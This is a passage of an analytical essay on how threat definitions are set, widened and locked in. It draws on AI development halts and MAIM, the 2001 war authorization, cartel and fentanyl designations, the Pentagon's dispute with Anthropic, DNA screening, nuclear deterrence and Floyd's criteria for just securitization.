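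| Part of the threat definition | Pivotal act | MAIM | Agreed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Humanity | Each state's own survival | Humanity |
| What is targeted | Every rival project that could build AGI | A rival state's bid for superintelligence | Any project beyond an agreed limit |
| On what evidence | The builder's judgement | Each state's own intelligence | Monitoring that governments have accepted |
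| Who decides | The builder | Any state able to disable the project | The parties to the agreement |
| What response is allowed | Whatever stops the others | Rising levels of interference, up to military attack | Whatever the agreement permits |
| For how long | No stated end | Some years, until states can verify each other's restraint | Until development can safely resume |

Under an agreement, an accused country could cite a text it had accepted and challenge the evidence against it. The claim would also have an audience with the legal power to approve the response, at least within the countries that joined. A treaty can include enforcement, although Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium treaty "toothless". In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky himself called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country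 that had not signed. For that country, the agreement would differ little from MAIM, because other governments would write the rule and judge the evidence. But the country would at least know the rule in advance, and if the treaty required a joint decision, one frightened government's suspicion would not be enough to authorize an attack.

Enforcement is also the least developed part of these proposals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation, find few concrete ideas beyond severe economic sanctions, and warn that inspections could reveal secrets unrelated to compliance. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions rather than drafting a treaty, and one of the unanswered questions is what computing equipment governments would have to monitor. They rate a halt as less likely than MAIM to end in war or loss of control, but those ratings are their own judgement.

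The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest. Barnett and Scher write that if rivals opened their projects to monitoring and dismantled some of their data centres, a system based on threats would come to resemble an Off Switch. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification, but think governments will accept it only under the pressure of deterrence. The camps disagree mainly about whether the threats or the agreement should come first. If the threats come first, states may have to live through several mistaken accusations before anyone agrees on what counts as a dangerous project.

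An agreed definition would also need regular revision. A limit on computing power would have to fall each time someone learned to train an equally capable model with fewer chips, and each reduction would extend the halt to more ordinary computing.

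## How a threat definition widens

Lowering a computing limit as chips and algorithms improve would openly widen the definition of a dangerous AI project, for a reason anyone could check. Governments have often widened threat definitions with less care, extending them from attackers to people who might become attackers, from an enemy to its associates, and from one kind of danger to another. Officials can also stretch a definition through daily practice, without anyone deciding to.

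### From attackers to anyone who could attack

Some writers on security have argued that emergency measures are becoming permanent and spreading to hypothetical dangers. Corry replied in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) that this argument conflates securitization with riskification. In Corry's terms, securitization targets a direct cause of harm, while riskification takes lasting precautions against the conditions that make harm possible, such as houses on a flood plain. Corry separated the two to keep the meaning of "securitization" precise.

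An attack has few direct causes, but many conditions make it possible. Nineteen men hijacked the planes on September 11, 2001, helped by weak cockpit doors, flying schools, and rules that allowed small knives on board. A threat definition that includes such conditions therefore covers far more people and objects than one limited to attackers. The measures also usually become milder than the bombing sometimes used against attackers. A flying school, for example, may have to check its students' identities.

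Climate policy shows the same trade-off. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that apocalyptic language about the climate rarely led to extraordinary measures and mostly supported routine risk management. Oels (2012) argued that climate risk was starting to change defence, migration and development policy, but admitted that the changes were still hard to detect. Riskification becomes more worrying if a government uses emergency powers to deal with something defined as broadly as a risk.

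In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a threat definition could widen. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then have banned nuclear physics or tried to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current.

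If one person in ten million would set off such a bomb, that is 800 people in a world of eight billion, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Nobody can tell in advance who the 800 are, so police who wanted to stop them all would have to watch everyone who could obtain the materials. Bostrom's most extreme illustration is a world where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags.

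Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Preventive policing is one of four possible remedies that The Next Web (2019) lists from the paper, along with restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, and global governance. Bostrom calls the argument a "pro tanto reason" for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he recognizes that the same tools could support a tyranny.

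If a black-ball technology exists, it is hard to argue against moving from watching suspects to watching everyone, but it is also hard to know when to do so. A worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, so a government that accepted the argument might have to start before anyone had invented the technology. Its threat definition would then cover the whole population because of something that might never exist.

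### From al-Qaeda to "associated forces"

Three days after September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the president to use force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or who harboured the people responsible. The White House had wanted a broader power to pre-empt future terrorism against the United States, but Congress refused. The text named no group or country, but it was generally understood to cover al-Qaeda and the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan.

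The 2001 authorization does not mention "associated forces". The Pentagon used that phrase in a 2004 order on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the Obama administration defended it in court in 2009, and Congress wrote it into a law on detention in 2011. In 2012 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force as an organized, armed group that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its coalition partners. For years the government would not publish a full list. In December 2016 it named the groups it was fighting under the authorization, including these three.

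| Group | Where US forces fought it | Connection to al-Qaeda |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula | Yemen | Formed as a branch in 2009 |
| Al-Shabaab | Somalia | Emerged around 2006 and formally joined in 2012 |
| Islamic State (ISIS) | Iraq, Syria and Libya | Grew out of the Iraqi branch; al-Qaeda disowned it in 2014 |

Stephanie Savell of Brown University counted 22 countries in which presidents had cited the authorization by 2021, for activities including air strikes, detention and support for other armies.

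Some of this widening is easy to defend. Without it, an armed group could escape the authorization by changing its name or recruiting new members. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to blow up an American airliner in December 2009, so it posed much the same danger as the original enemy.

ISIS was harder to fit under the 2001 authorization because it was fighting al-Qaeda's own branch in Syria when the United States began bombing it in August 2014. The Obama administration argued that the authorization still covered ISIS because the group had fought Americans as al-Qaeda in Iraq and claimed to be Osama bin Laden's true heir. Obama asked for a separate authorization in 2015, but Congress never voted on one. Congress, the audience that had refused a general war on terrorism in 2001, therefore never clearly accepted or rejected one of the largest extensions of the war it did authorize. Nathan Smith,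 an army captain, sued in 2016, arguing that the war against ISIS was illegal, but a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether it was.

### From crime to terrorism and mass destruction

A threat definition can also widen to include groups that, unlike associated forces, don't resemble the original enemy. In February 2025 the US government began treating a category of crime as terrorism when it designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organizations. ABC News' *US designates 2 new Mexican cartels as foreign terrorist organizations* (2026) reports that the government added two more in July 2026.

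The cartels kill officials and terrorize towns, and the legal definition of terrorist activity covers assassination. But that definition excludes the use of guns and explosives "for mere personal monetary gain", which describes much of what drug traffickers do. Reason's *Calling cartels ‘narcoterrorists’ turns drug enforcement into war making* (2026) uses the example of Brazil's gangs to argue that the terrorist label is tempting but misleading, and unlikely to stop drugs.

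The law on terrorist designations lets the government freeze a group's assets, bar its members from the country and prosecute its supporters, but it does not authorize military force. In September 2025, US forces nonetheless began destroying boats that the administration said carried drugs for designated groups, and President Trump told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with cartels. *Trump's novel legal strategy pummels alleged 'narco-terrorists'* (Crozier, 2026) traces the military actions and a wave of federal charges to the designations. A listed group can ask a court to review its designation, but a drug cartel has little reason to do so.

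In December 2025 Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. His order, quoted by Cushing and Masnick in *fentanyl*, gives three main reasons: the drug has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, its sale pays for cartel violence, and organized adversaries could use it in a large attack. Only the last describes a weapon in the usual sense, since dealers want their customers to survive and buy again, and many other goods can finance violence.

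A fentanyl attack is possible. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas containing related drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. But the order cites only the "potential" for an attack, and it directs officials to consider military help under a law written for emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. Techdirt's *Trump Declares Fentanyl To Be A ‘Weapon Of Mass Destruction’* (2025) treats the order as a pretext for more boat strikes and domestic use of the military.

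Supporters of the designation have also begun to ask the government for proof that it works, including Richardson (2026) in *We Told Washington to Treat Illicit Fentanyl As a National Security Threat*. Any success will be hard to measure, because deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to 48,000 in 2024, before the order.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" depended on the meaning of a few verbs. The company had supplied its AI model, Claude, to US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree and announced the designation when it refused.

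In 2010, Congress created the first of the two powers he used, out of fear that hostile suppliers would plant faulty or malicious code. The power covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. A four-page Pentagon memo argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms amounted to an "operational veto".

Judge Rita Lin rejected that reading on 27 August 2026. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) holds that the law concerns covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. It finds that Anthropic cannot access or alter Claude once it is running on military systems, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for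 criticism.

The ruling also describes how the safeguards failed. The Pentagon's rules called for its intelligence chief to write a risk assessment, but the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote it instead. The law required the Pentagon to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, and Lin found no sign that it had. Hegseth also forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The government later admitted that this order had no statutory basis.

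The second power comes from a 2018 law that refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to "manipulate" instead of "subvert". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, with no need for a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and deliberate subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk by enforcing contract limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

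The Pentagon has a real interest at stake. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, as Lin pointed out and Anthropic had offered to help it do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority also suggested that AI's unpredictability could help justify the label. Other companies' models are unpredictable too, so the Pentagon could use that reason to designate almost any AI supplier it had stopped trusting.

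The two rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 law survived Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

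### Widening by routine

Didier Bigo and the Paris School study changes that give opponents much less to attack than the orders, memos and legal arguments left by the changes above. Bigo describes police, border and intelligence officers as members of one professional world, in which agencies compete for budgets and for the authority to say what is dangerous. The officers share tools, training and data, so they come to see terrorism, crime and migration as parts of a single problem. A database built for one may then seem an obvious resource for the others.

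The European Union's fingerprint database, Eurodac, shows how a threat definition can widen. It opened in 2003 to help governments decide which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015 police have been able to search asylum seekers' fingerprints in it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age for collecting this data from 14 to six. European lawmakers approved each change by ordinary procedure, without anyone having to declare that asylum seekers threatened Europe's survival.

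A definition can widen while its text stays the same. US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Inflation has cut the value of that sum by more than four-fifths, so the rule now covers many ordinary purchases that would once have fallen below the threshold. Similarly, a fixed limit on computing power for AI would cover more projects as chips became cheaper.

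The Paris School's approach explains gradual change well, but it can make every database look like a step towards emergency rule. Investigators sometimes catch a murderer using data that another agency collected for a different purpose. Judging such an extension requires knowing how many people it affects and how often it helps.

### A million DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins. Suppose a screening network checks a million orders a year, of which 10 are dangerous. If its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders, there will be about 10,000 false alarms a year. If a wider definition of the threat raises that rate to 5%, there will be about 50,000.

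Suppose also that the narrow definition catches eight of the dangerous orders and the wide one catches all 10.

| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders caught | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless orders flagged | about 10,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of flagged orders that are dangerous | about 1 in 1,250 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Staff time at 30 minutes per flagged order | about 5,000 hours | about 25,000 hours |

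The wide definition catches two more dangerous orders but raises 40,000 more false alarms, or 20,000 for each extra dangerous order caught. That may be worthwhile if one missed order could start a pandemic. But if the network hires no more staff, the time to review each flagged order falls from 30 minutes to six. Tired reviewers who see 5,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one may start approving everything, and the wide definition could then stop fewer dangerous orders than the narrow one.

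The false alarms will also delay the same scientists repeatedly, because a laboratory that studies vaccines orders suspicious sequences more often than one that studies yeast. If the network treats earlier flags as evidence, these scientists will look more dangerous each year although they have done nothing wrong. An official who proposes to stop flagging a category also risks being blamed for anything the network later misses.

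### Telling adaptation from drift

A threat definition that cannot widen will eventually miss a threat. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that DNA screening software often failed to recognize them. Software makers updated their programs, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. A fixed list of known sequences would have left the gap open to anyone who read the research.

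That update was a justified widening, and the reasons can be used to test others. Screening had always addressed the same danger, that somebody would make a harmful biological agent. The team showed that the old rule missed it and measured how well the new one worked. The response also stayed the same, since a flagged order still led to a review.

The bombing of ISIS meets these tests only in part. ISIS was plainly dangerous, but its danger came increasingly from a separate war, and Congress, which had adopted the definition, never voted on the new reading. The fentanyl order meets them less well. It cites a well-documented danger, overdoses, but invokes powers designed for another danger, which it describes only as possible. The Pentagon applied a rule about sabotage to a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, and withheld its reasons from the company until after the company had sued.

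The tests cannot settle every case. A shield's operators may face a new danger that will do its damage before a legislature can vote. They could apply a wider definition provisionally, as long as it expires unless the body that approved the original definition adopts it. Slow widening is harder to notice because each step looks small. Operators could make it visible by publishing how many people or objects they flag each year under each part of the definition, and how many of those prove dangerous. In the DNA example, those figures would show that flagged orders rose fivefold and that the extra flags caught two more dangerous orders. The scientists whose orders keep arriving late could then ask whether the network should narrow its definition or hire more reviewers.

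## Why first definitions persist

A DNA screening network might struggle to narrow its definition even if it agreed that the definition was too wide. By the time a definition's faults are obvious, people have often built so much around it that it has become too costly or too embedded to change, a condition called lock-in. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case. After 1945 the American and Soviet governments could have defined the bomb itself as the threat, but each settled on the other side's bomb, then built forces, industries and alliances around that definition.

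*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, which builds on Sears's work, argues that the result occurred because people disagreed about the danger while change was still easy and because they pay too little attention to rare disasters.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The timing problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people could easily control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In Collingridge's example, governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, other technologies had come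 to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also politically difficult, because a successful technology gains supporters who have an interest in keeping it.

In 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and leading scientists and many politicians were calling for international control or even a world government. According to the 2026 lock-in article, President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By 1983, when scientists published the first major study of nuclear winter, the two superpowers had more than 50,000 warheads.

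Unlike with the car, some people foresaw the danger of the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by James Franck, warned of a nuclear arms race. Disagreement was a bigger obstacle than ignorance, so better forecasts might not have prevented lock-in unless someone also persuaded the two governments that could act on them.

The dilemma is only a tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial countries have controlled many new technologies because the harm came from familiar causes, such as known pollutants. For example, they put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But controlling a technology late works only if the damage in the meantime is bearable, and the damage from a nuclear war would not be.

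### Why rare disasters get little attention

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people use up something they share, such as a fishery. Fishing communities can watch their catches shrink and learn to cooperate, but nobody can learn from repeated experience of a disaster that might happen only once. Wiener considers this lack of experience a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is.

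Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect rare catastrophes. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and they can recall no example of a global nuclear war. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths. Finally, the threat of punishment does little to deter leaders or companies from causing a catastrophe, because the courts might not survive it. Experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about dangers it has experienced.

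Surveys partly support this account. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, but most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. In *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) suggested that this was because people thought they could do nothing about nuclear war and saw it as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was a problem now. Fiske, in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, similarly found that people had horrifying beliefs about nuclear war but showed relatively little emotion and took relatively little action. In *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), the FrameWorks Institute was still looking for ways to make Americans care about the issue.

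These people had not forgotten the danger or dismissed it as tiny, so a failure to recall examples cannot be the whole explanation. Helplessness also seems to matter. In either case, a threat definition can outlast the alarm that produced it. Leaders need an audience's acceptance to start emergency measures, but the measures may continue simply because the audience is not paying attention.

### The arithmetic of a standing risk

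A danger that seems small in any one year can become large over a century. If the chance of a nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war in that time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per year | Within 4 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
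| 1% | 4% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 8% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |

If the chance of war is 1% a year, a president who serves four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before one starts. The next president faces the same odds and has the same reason to leave the problem to a successor, yet a war within 100 years is more likely than not.

Nobody knows the value of p. The political scientist John Mueller (2018) observes that after almost 75 years of warnings about apocalypse, "both we and the weapons are still here". That record is evidence against a high yearly risk but is little evidence for or against a low one. If the risk had been 5% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%.

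The formula also assumes a constant yearly risk, but the risk probably rises sharply in a crisis. Lewis-Jones cites a war game of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in which three of 15 rounds ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange. The risk could also fall. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of war would never exceed about 18%. The 2026 article's warning that relying on deterrence forever must end in disaster therefore holds only if the yearly risk does not keep shrinking towards zero.

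The article also argues that nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer but much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that without the bomb there would be a 2% yearly chance of a war that kills 50 million people, and with it a 0.5% yearly chance of one that kills two billion. Over 50 years, the bomb cuts the chance of a major war from 64% to 22%, but it raises the average toll from one million deaths a year to 10 million. People in each generation who care mainly about avoiding war in their own lifetimes therefore have reason to keep the bomb.

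According to the article, climate engineering is likely to raise the same problem. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet while continuing to burn fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. In any given year, such an interruption might seem unlikely enough to ignore.

### Four sources of persistence

The dilemma and the arithmetic explain why people put off change. Change then becomes harder the longer they wait, because of sunk investment, institutions that depend on the threat, secrecy and habit.

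Money already spent should not affect what a government does next, but it helps first definitions persist because it leaves behind equipment, trained staff and requirements written around them. In July 2024 the Pentagon found that replacing its land-based nuclear missiles would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020. It decided to continue because no cheaper option would meet the military's requirements. Those requirements were based on the assumption that the country needed such missiles, so the Pentagon could not easily conclude otherwise.

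A first definition can persist because institutions' budgets depend on the threat. Senators from the states that host US intercontinental ballistic missiles defend them partly because the bases provide jobs, and Congress has repeatedly barred the Pentagon from deploying fewer than 400. The people who run and supply the missiles may sincerely believe the country needs them. But they also have much of the relevant expertise, so a government reassessing the threat has to ask people who would lose work if it had declined.

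**Secrecy can hide evidence of error.** In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, but the public did not see his report until 2013. For half a century, people who argued that the weapons were too dangerous to keep could not cite some of their best evidence. Some secrecy is necessary, since a bomb design would help others build one. But *Technology, politics, and the secretization of nuclear knowledge* (2026) argues that the special rules for nuclear secrets owe more to history than to technical necessity. Secrecy does not explain everything, because leaders with access to the secrets were overconfident too. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of David Holloway's history of the subject, Shaw (2026) writes of leaders' "wild overestimation of their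 control over the prospect of nuclear war".

First definitions persist partly out of habit, because people eventually stop asking why a policy exists. Beaumont notes that scholars have studied why states acquire nuclear weapons, and why some have none, but have largely ignored why the great powers keep theirs. Herzog (2026), in *After Nuclear Deterrence*, says that most nuclear-armed states rarely treat it as legitimate to ask whether security could rest on anything else. Vaughan (2024), in *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, complains that even scholars have not seriously imagined what a disarmed world would look like.

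Lewis-Jones thinks the habit has a deeper cause, which is that states come to depend on deterrence for their sense of identity. Scholars call a stable sense of identity "ontological security". A state can get it from a routine that endangers its physical survival, such as a long rivalry that defines who its enemy is and what it stands for. NATO, for example, says it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but the United States and the Soviet Union went on relying on deterrence. Lewis-Jones concludes that survival cannot be their real motive.

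That conclusion is too strong. A government may keep its weapons because it fears it would not survive if it disarmed and its rival did not. Identity is a better explanation where the outside danger has faded. Britain and France kept their weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they had no comparable enemy, although they could also say that they were insuring against a new one. Lewis-Jones also thinks liberal states could change, since threatening to kill millions of civilians conflicts with the values they believe they hold. They could base their identity on those values instead, and agree with their rivals on a "common security" that protects both sides.

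Change is possible despite these obstacles. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when it faced fewer enemies and its government wanted to end the country's isolation. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But the states that made most of those cuts still define the threat as a rival's weapons and still answer it with their own.

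### What this implies for an automated shield

Nobody has studied lock-in in an automated shield against dangerous AI, because none exists. The following is an inference from the nuclear case.

In such a shield, the definition of the threat would be built into software, sensors and training data as well as written into law. Suppose governments built one that found dangerous AI projects by their electricity use and purchases of advanced chips. If researchers later learned to train equally dangerous models on many small computers, lawyers could rewrite the legal definition in a week, but the shield's meters would still be at large data centres. Replacing them could take years, and the agency that owned them would have an incentive to say that large data centres remained the main danger.

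Training data could preserve the founders' judgement less visibly. If engineers trained the software on projects that the founders had labelled dangerous or safe, it would learn their mistakes along with their insights. When the software flagged a project and the operators shut it down, engineers might then add that project to the data as another dangerous example, even though nobody had found out whether it would have done harm. Retraining on the same labels would reproduce the mistakes.

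Secrecy would make such errors harder to find. Operators would have good reason to hide exactly what triggers the shield, since developers could use that information to evade it, but outside researchers would then be unable to test it. People would also get used to relying on the shield, because each year without a catastrophe would look like proof that it worked, even if no project had been dangerous.

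Engineers can replace software more quickly than missiles. The makers of DNA screening software updated their programs after researchers showed them what the old versions missed. But those researchers could test the software and publish the results, which they could not do with a secret shield.

### The value of commitments that are hard to undo

Lock-in can also be useful. Deterrence works only if rivals and allies believe that a government will keep its word. If an American president could easily drop the promise to defend Japan and South Korea, both countries would have more reason to build their own nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* argues that war between great powers is still unlikely despite new weapons and riskier behaviour by some states. On this view, trying to unsettle a system that has kept the peace is riskier than keeping it.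 Mueller quotes Winston Churchill's 1955 prediction that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror", but he has long doubted that nuclear weapons caused the peace. If he is right, keeping them does less good than their defenders suppose.

Treaties also need to be hard to abandon. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist, argues that lock-in can leave states with less ability and less incentive to depart from rules they have agreed on. Arms control has suffered from too little lock-in. *Framing the Bomb* dates a wave of collapsing nuclear agreements from 2019, when the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended. Either side could leave that treaty on six months' notice. An AI agreement that members could redefine whenever it became inconvenient would give them little reason to hold back.

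Precautions can also benefit from being embedded. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes of risk management, because engineers built safety into equipment, training and routines that no single manager can easily remove. Both industries also record many minor failures and learn from them before a major one occurs. Nuclear deterrence offers fewer chances to learn this way, and a shield that strikes only once in decades would offer almost none.

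Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can know how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Heavy spending would be wasteful if they turned out to be trivial. But Croy accepts the expense where people can reliably predict serious danger. The designers of a shield that could bomb a data centre would already know that one mistaken designation might kill people or start a war.

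## When a threat declaration is justified and how it should end

A threat declaration can persuade its audience and still be wrong, as the claims about Iraq's weapons were in 2003. Securitization theory explains why people accept such claims but offers no test of whether anyone should make them. Rita Floyd proposes one in *The Morality of Security* (2019) by adapting the just war tradition, a centuries-old debate about when a war is justified and how armies may fight it. Securitization need not involve killing, but like war it involves acts that people would normally condemn, and leaders have used both for dubious ends.

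Floyd is concerned only with severe cases. By her definition, securitization requires measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, usually because of the harm they risk. Her *Symposium introduction*, which opens a debate with four critics, restates the book's eleven criteria.

| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat, of sufficiently high probability, to a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
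| Starting | Just referent object | The thing under threat meets basic human needs or contributes to them; a state must also respect the needs of outsiders |
| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect the referent object it named |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good, counting only protection from the threat, exceeds the expected harm |
| Starting | Chance of success | Emergency measures are more likely to work than less harmful options |
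| Conducting | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them |
| Conducting | Necessity | The measures seem effective, aim at the least overall harm, and hurt the referent object less than giving them up would |
| Conducting | Discrimination | The people who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | Just measures end when the original threat and any related new ones are over; unjust measures end at once |
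| Ending | Action | Leaders ideally announce the end in public and stop the security language and measures immediately |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Leaders take restorative steps so that the emergency does not return |

The rights in the eighth criterion include the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention. Meeting the five starting criteria permits emergency measures but does not require them. Floyd's standard is so demanding that, she admits, no real case may ever have met it.

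Just war theorists usually add two tests, last resort and legitimate authority. Floyd uses last resort only to decide when securitization becomes a duty. She omits authority because groups other than states can also securitize, and she expects the tests of referent object and intention to rule out those who act for their own benefit. So a company planning a pivotal act would not fail her test just because nobody had authorized it.

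### Why the threat must be real

The Copenhagen School studies how people construct threats and declines to "peek behind" a claim to see whether the danger exists. Floyd has to check, because she thinks only a real danger can justify breaking the rules, and that without one the other criteria cannot be met even in principle. The danger may come from an aggressor, from someone who causes harm unintentionally, or from no one, as with a flood.

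Wæver rejects the idea that objective facts or universal principles could determine when securitizing is justified. According to Hansen, Wæver sees each political situation as unique and holds people responsible for the choice they make in it. He accepts that securitizing is occasionally the responsible choice. Floyd's criteria have the advantage of giving outsiders specific standards for criticizing a leader who chooses badly.

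But someone still has to judge whether the threat is real. When the danger comes from a rival, Floyd would examine the rival's intentions and capabilities and compare its words with its deeds. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that deeds are ambiguous, because a frightened state and an aggressive one may both buy weapons. Baciu (2024), in a review of Floyd's later book *The Duty to Secure*, asks from whose perspective a securitization is just, and doubts that Floyd's call to rethink objectivity could work in contested politics.

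Floyd holds that whether defence is permissible depends on what the available evidence suggests, so certainty is not required. This is a sensible standard for people who must act before they know everything, but it leaves open who should weigh the evidence when governments disagree.

### When declaring a threat becomes a duty

In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd argues that securitization is sometimes obligatory. In her chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, it becomes obligatory at "must cause", the point when an actor has tried the relevant less harmful alternatives and they have failed. Until then, she values leaders' freedom to choose their response, but gives it less weight as evidence grows that nothing milder will work.

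In one of her hypothetical cases, a government facing famine during a drought could buy food abroad, appeal for donations or seize private grain stores. If the first two fail and people are starving, seizing the grain becomes an obligation.

The duty falls first on states, which owe it to the people in their territory. An unjust government must also protect those people, but it may not use emergency measures to save its own regime. If nobody else can protect them, Floyd assigns the duty to the UN Security Council, because she reads the UN Charter as a kind of social contract between the council and the world's people. *The Duty to Secure* points out that the existing "responsibility to protect" doctrine does not cover unintended threats, such as an asteroid.

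Floyd ends the book by warning that even mandatory securitization is a necessary evil. She would rather leaders removed the sources of insecurity than kept responding to emergencies.

### A checklist in the wrong hands

A leader who wants emergency powers could claim to meet Floyd's criteria without meeting them. She concedes that warmongering politicians have abused just war theory in this way, but replies that the same ideas also help the public hold leaders to account, citing the debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The example only partly supports her, because critics could use these ideas to condemn the invasion but did not prevent it.

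In the symposium, the criminologist Ian Loader doubts that anyone will work through such a list in a crisis, because weighing the likely results of action and inaction takes time, and declaring an emergency implies that there is none. Floyd answers that there is often more time than leaders admit. In Britain in 2020, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first advising people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the start of a legal lockdown. An automated shield might leave its operators only minutes, so its designers would have to apply the criteria when they wrote the threat definition.

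The legal scholar Fiona de Londras questions whether Floyd's theory covers permanent security measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council ordered every UN member to change its criminal law to suppress the financing of terrorism. The new laws and agencies were permanent from the start, so they hardly count as exceptional measures, and the theory may not apply to them at all. Floyd grants the point and suggests that a separate theory of routine security management would have to give more weight to public consent. A shield is also a permanent system, so much of its daily work could fall outside Floyd's criteria too.

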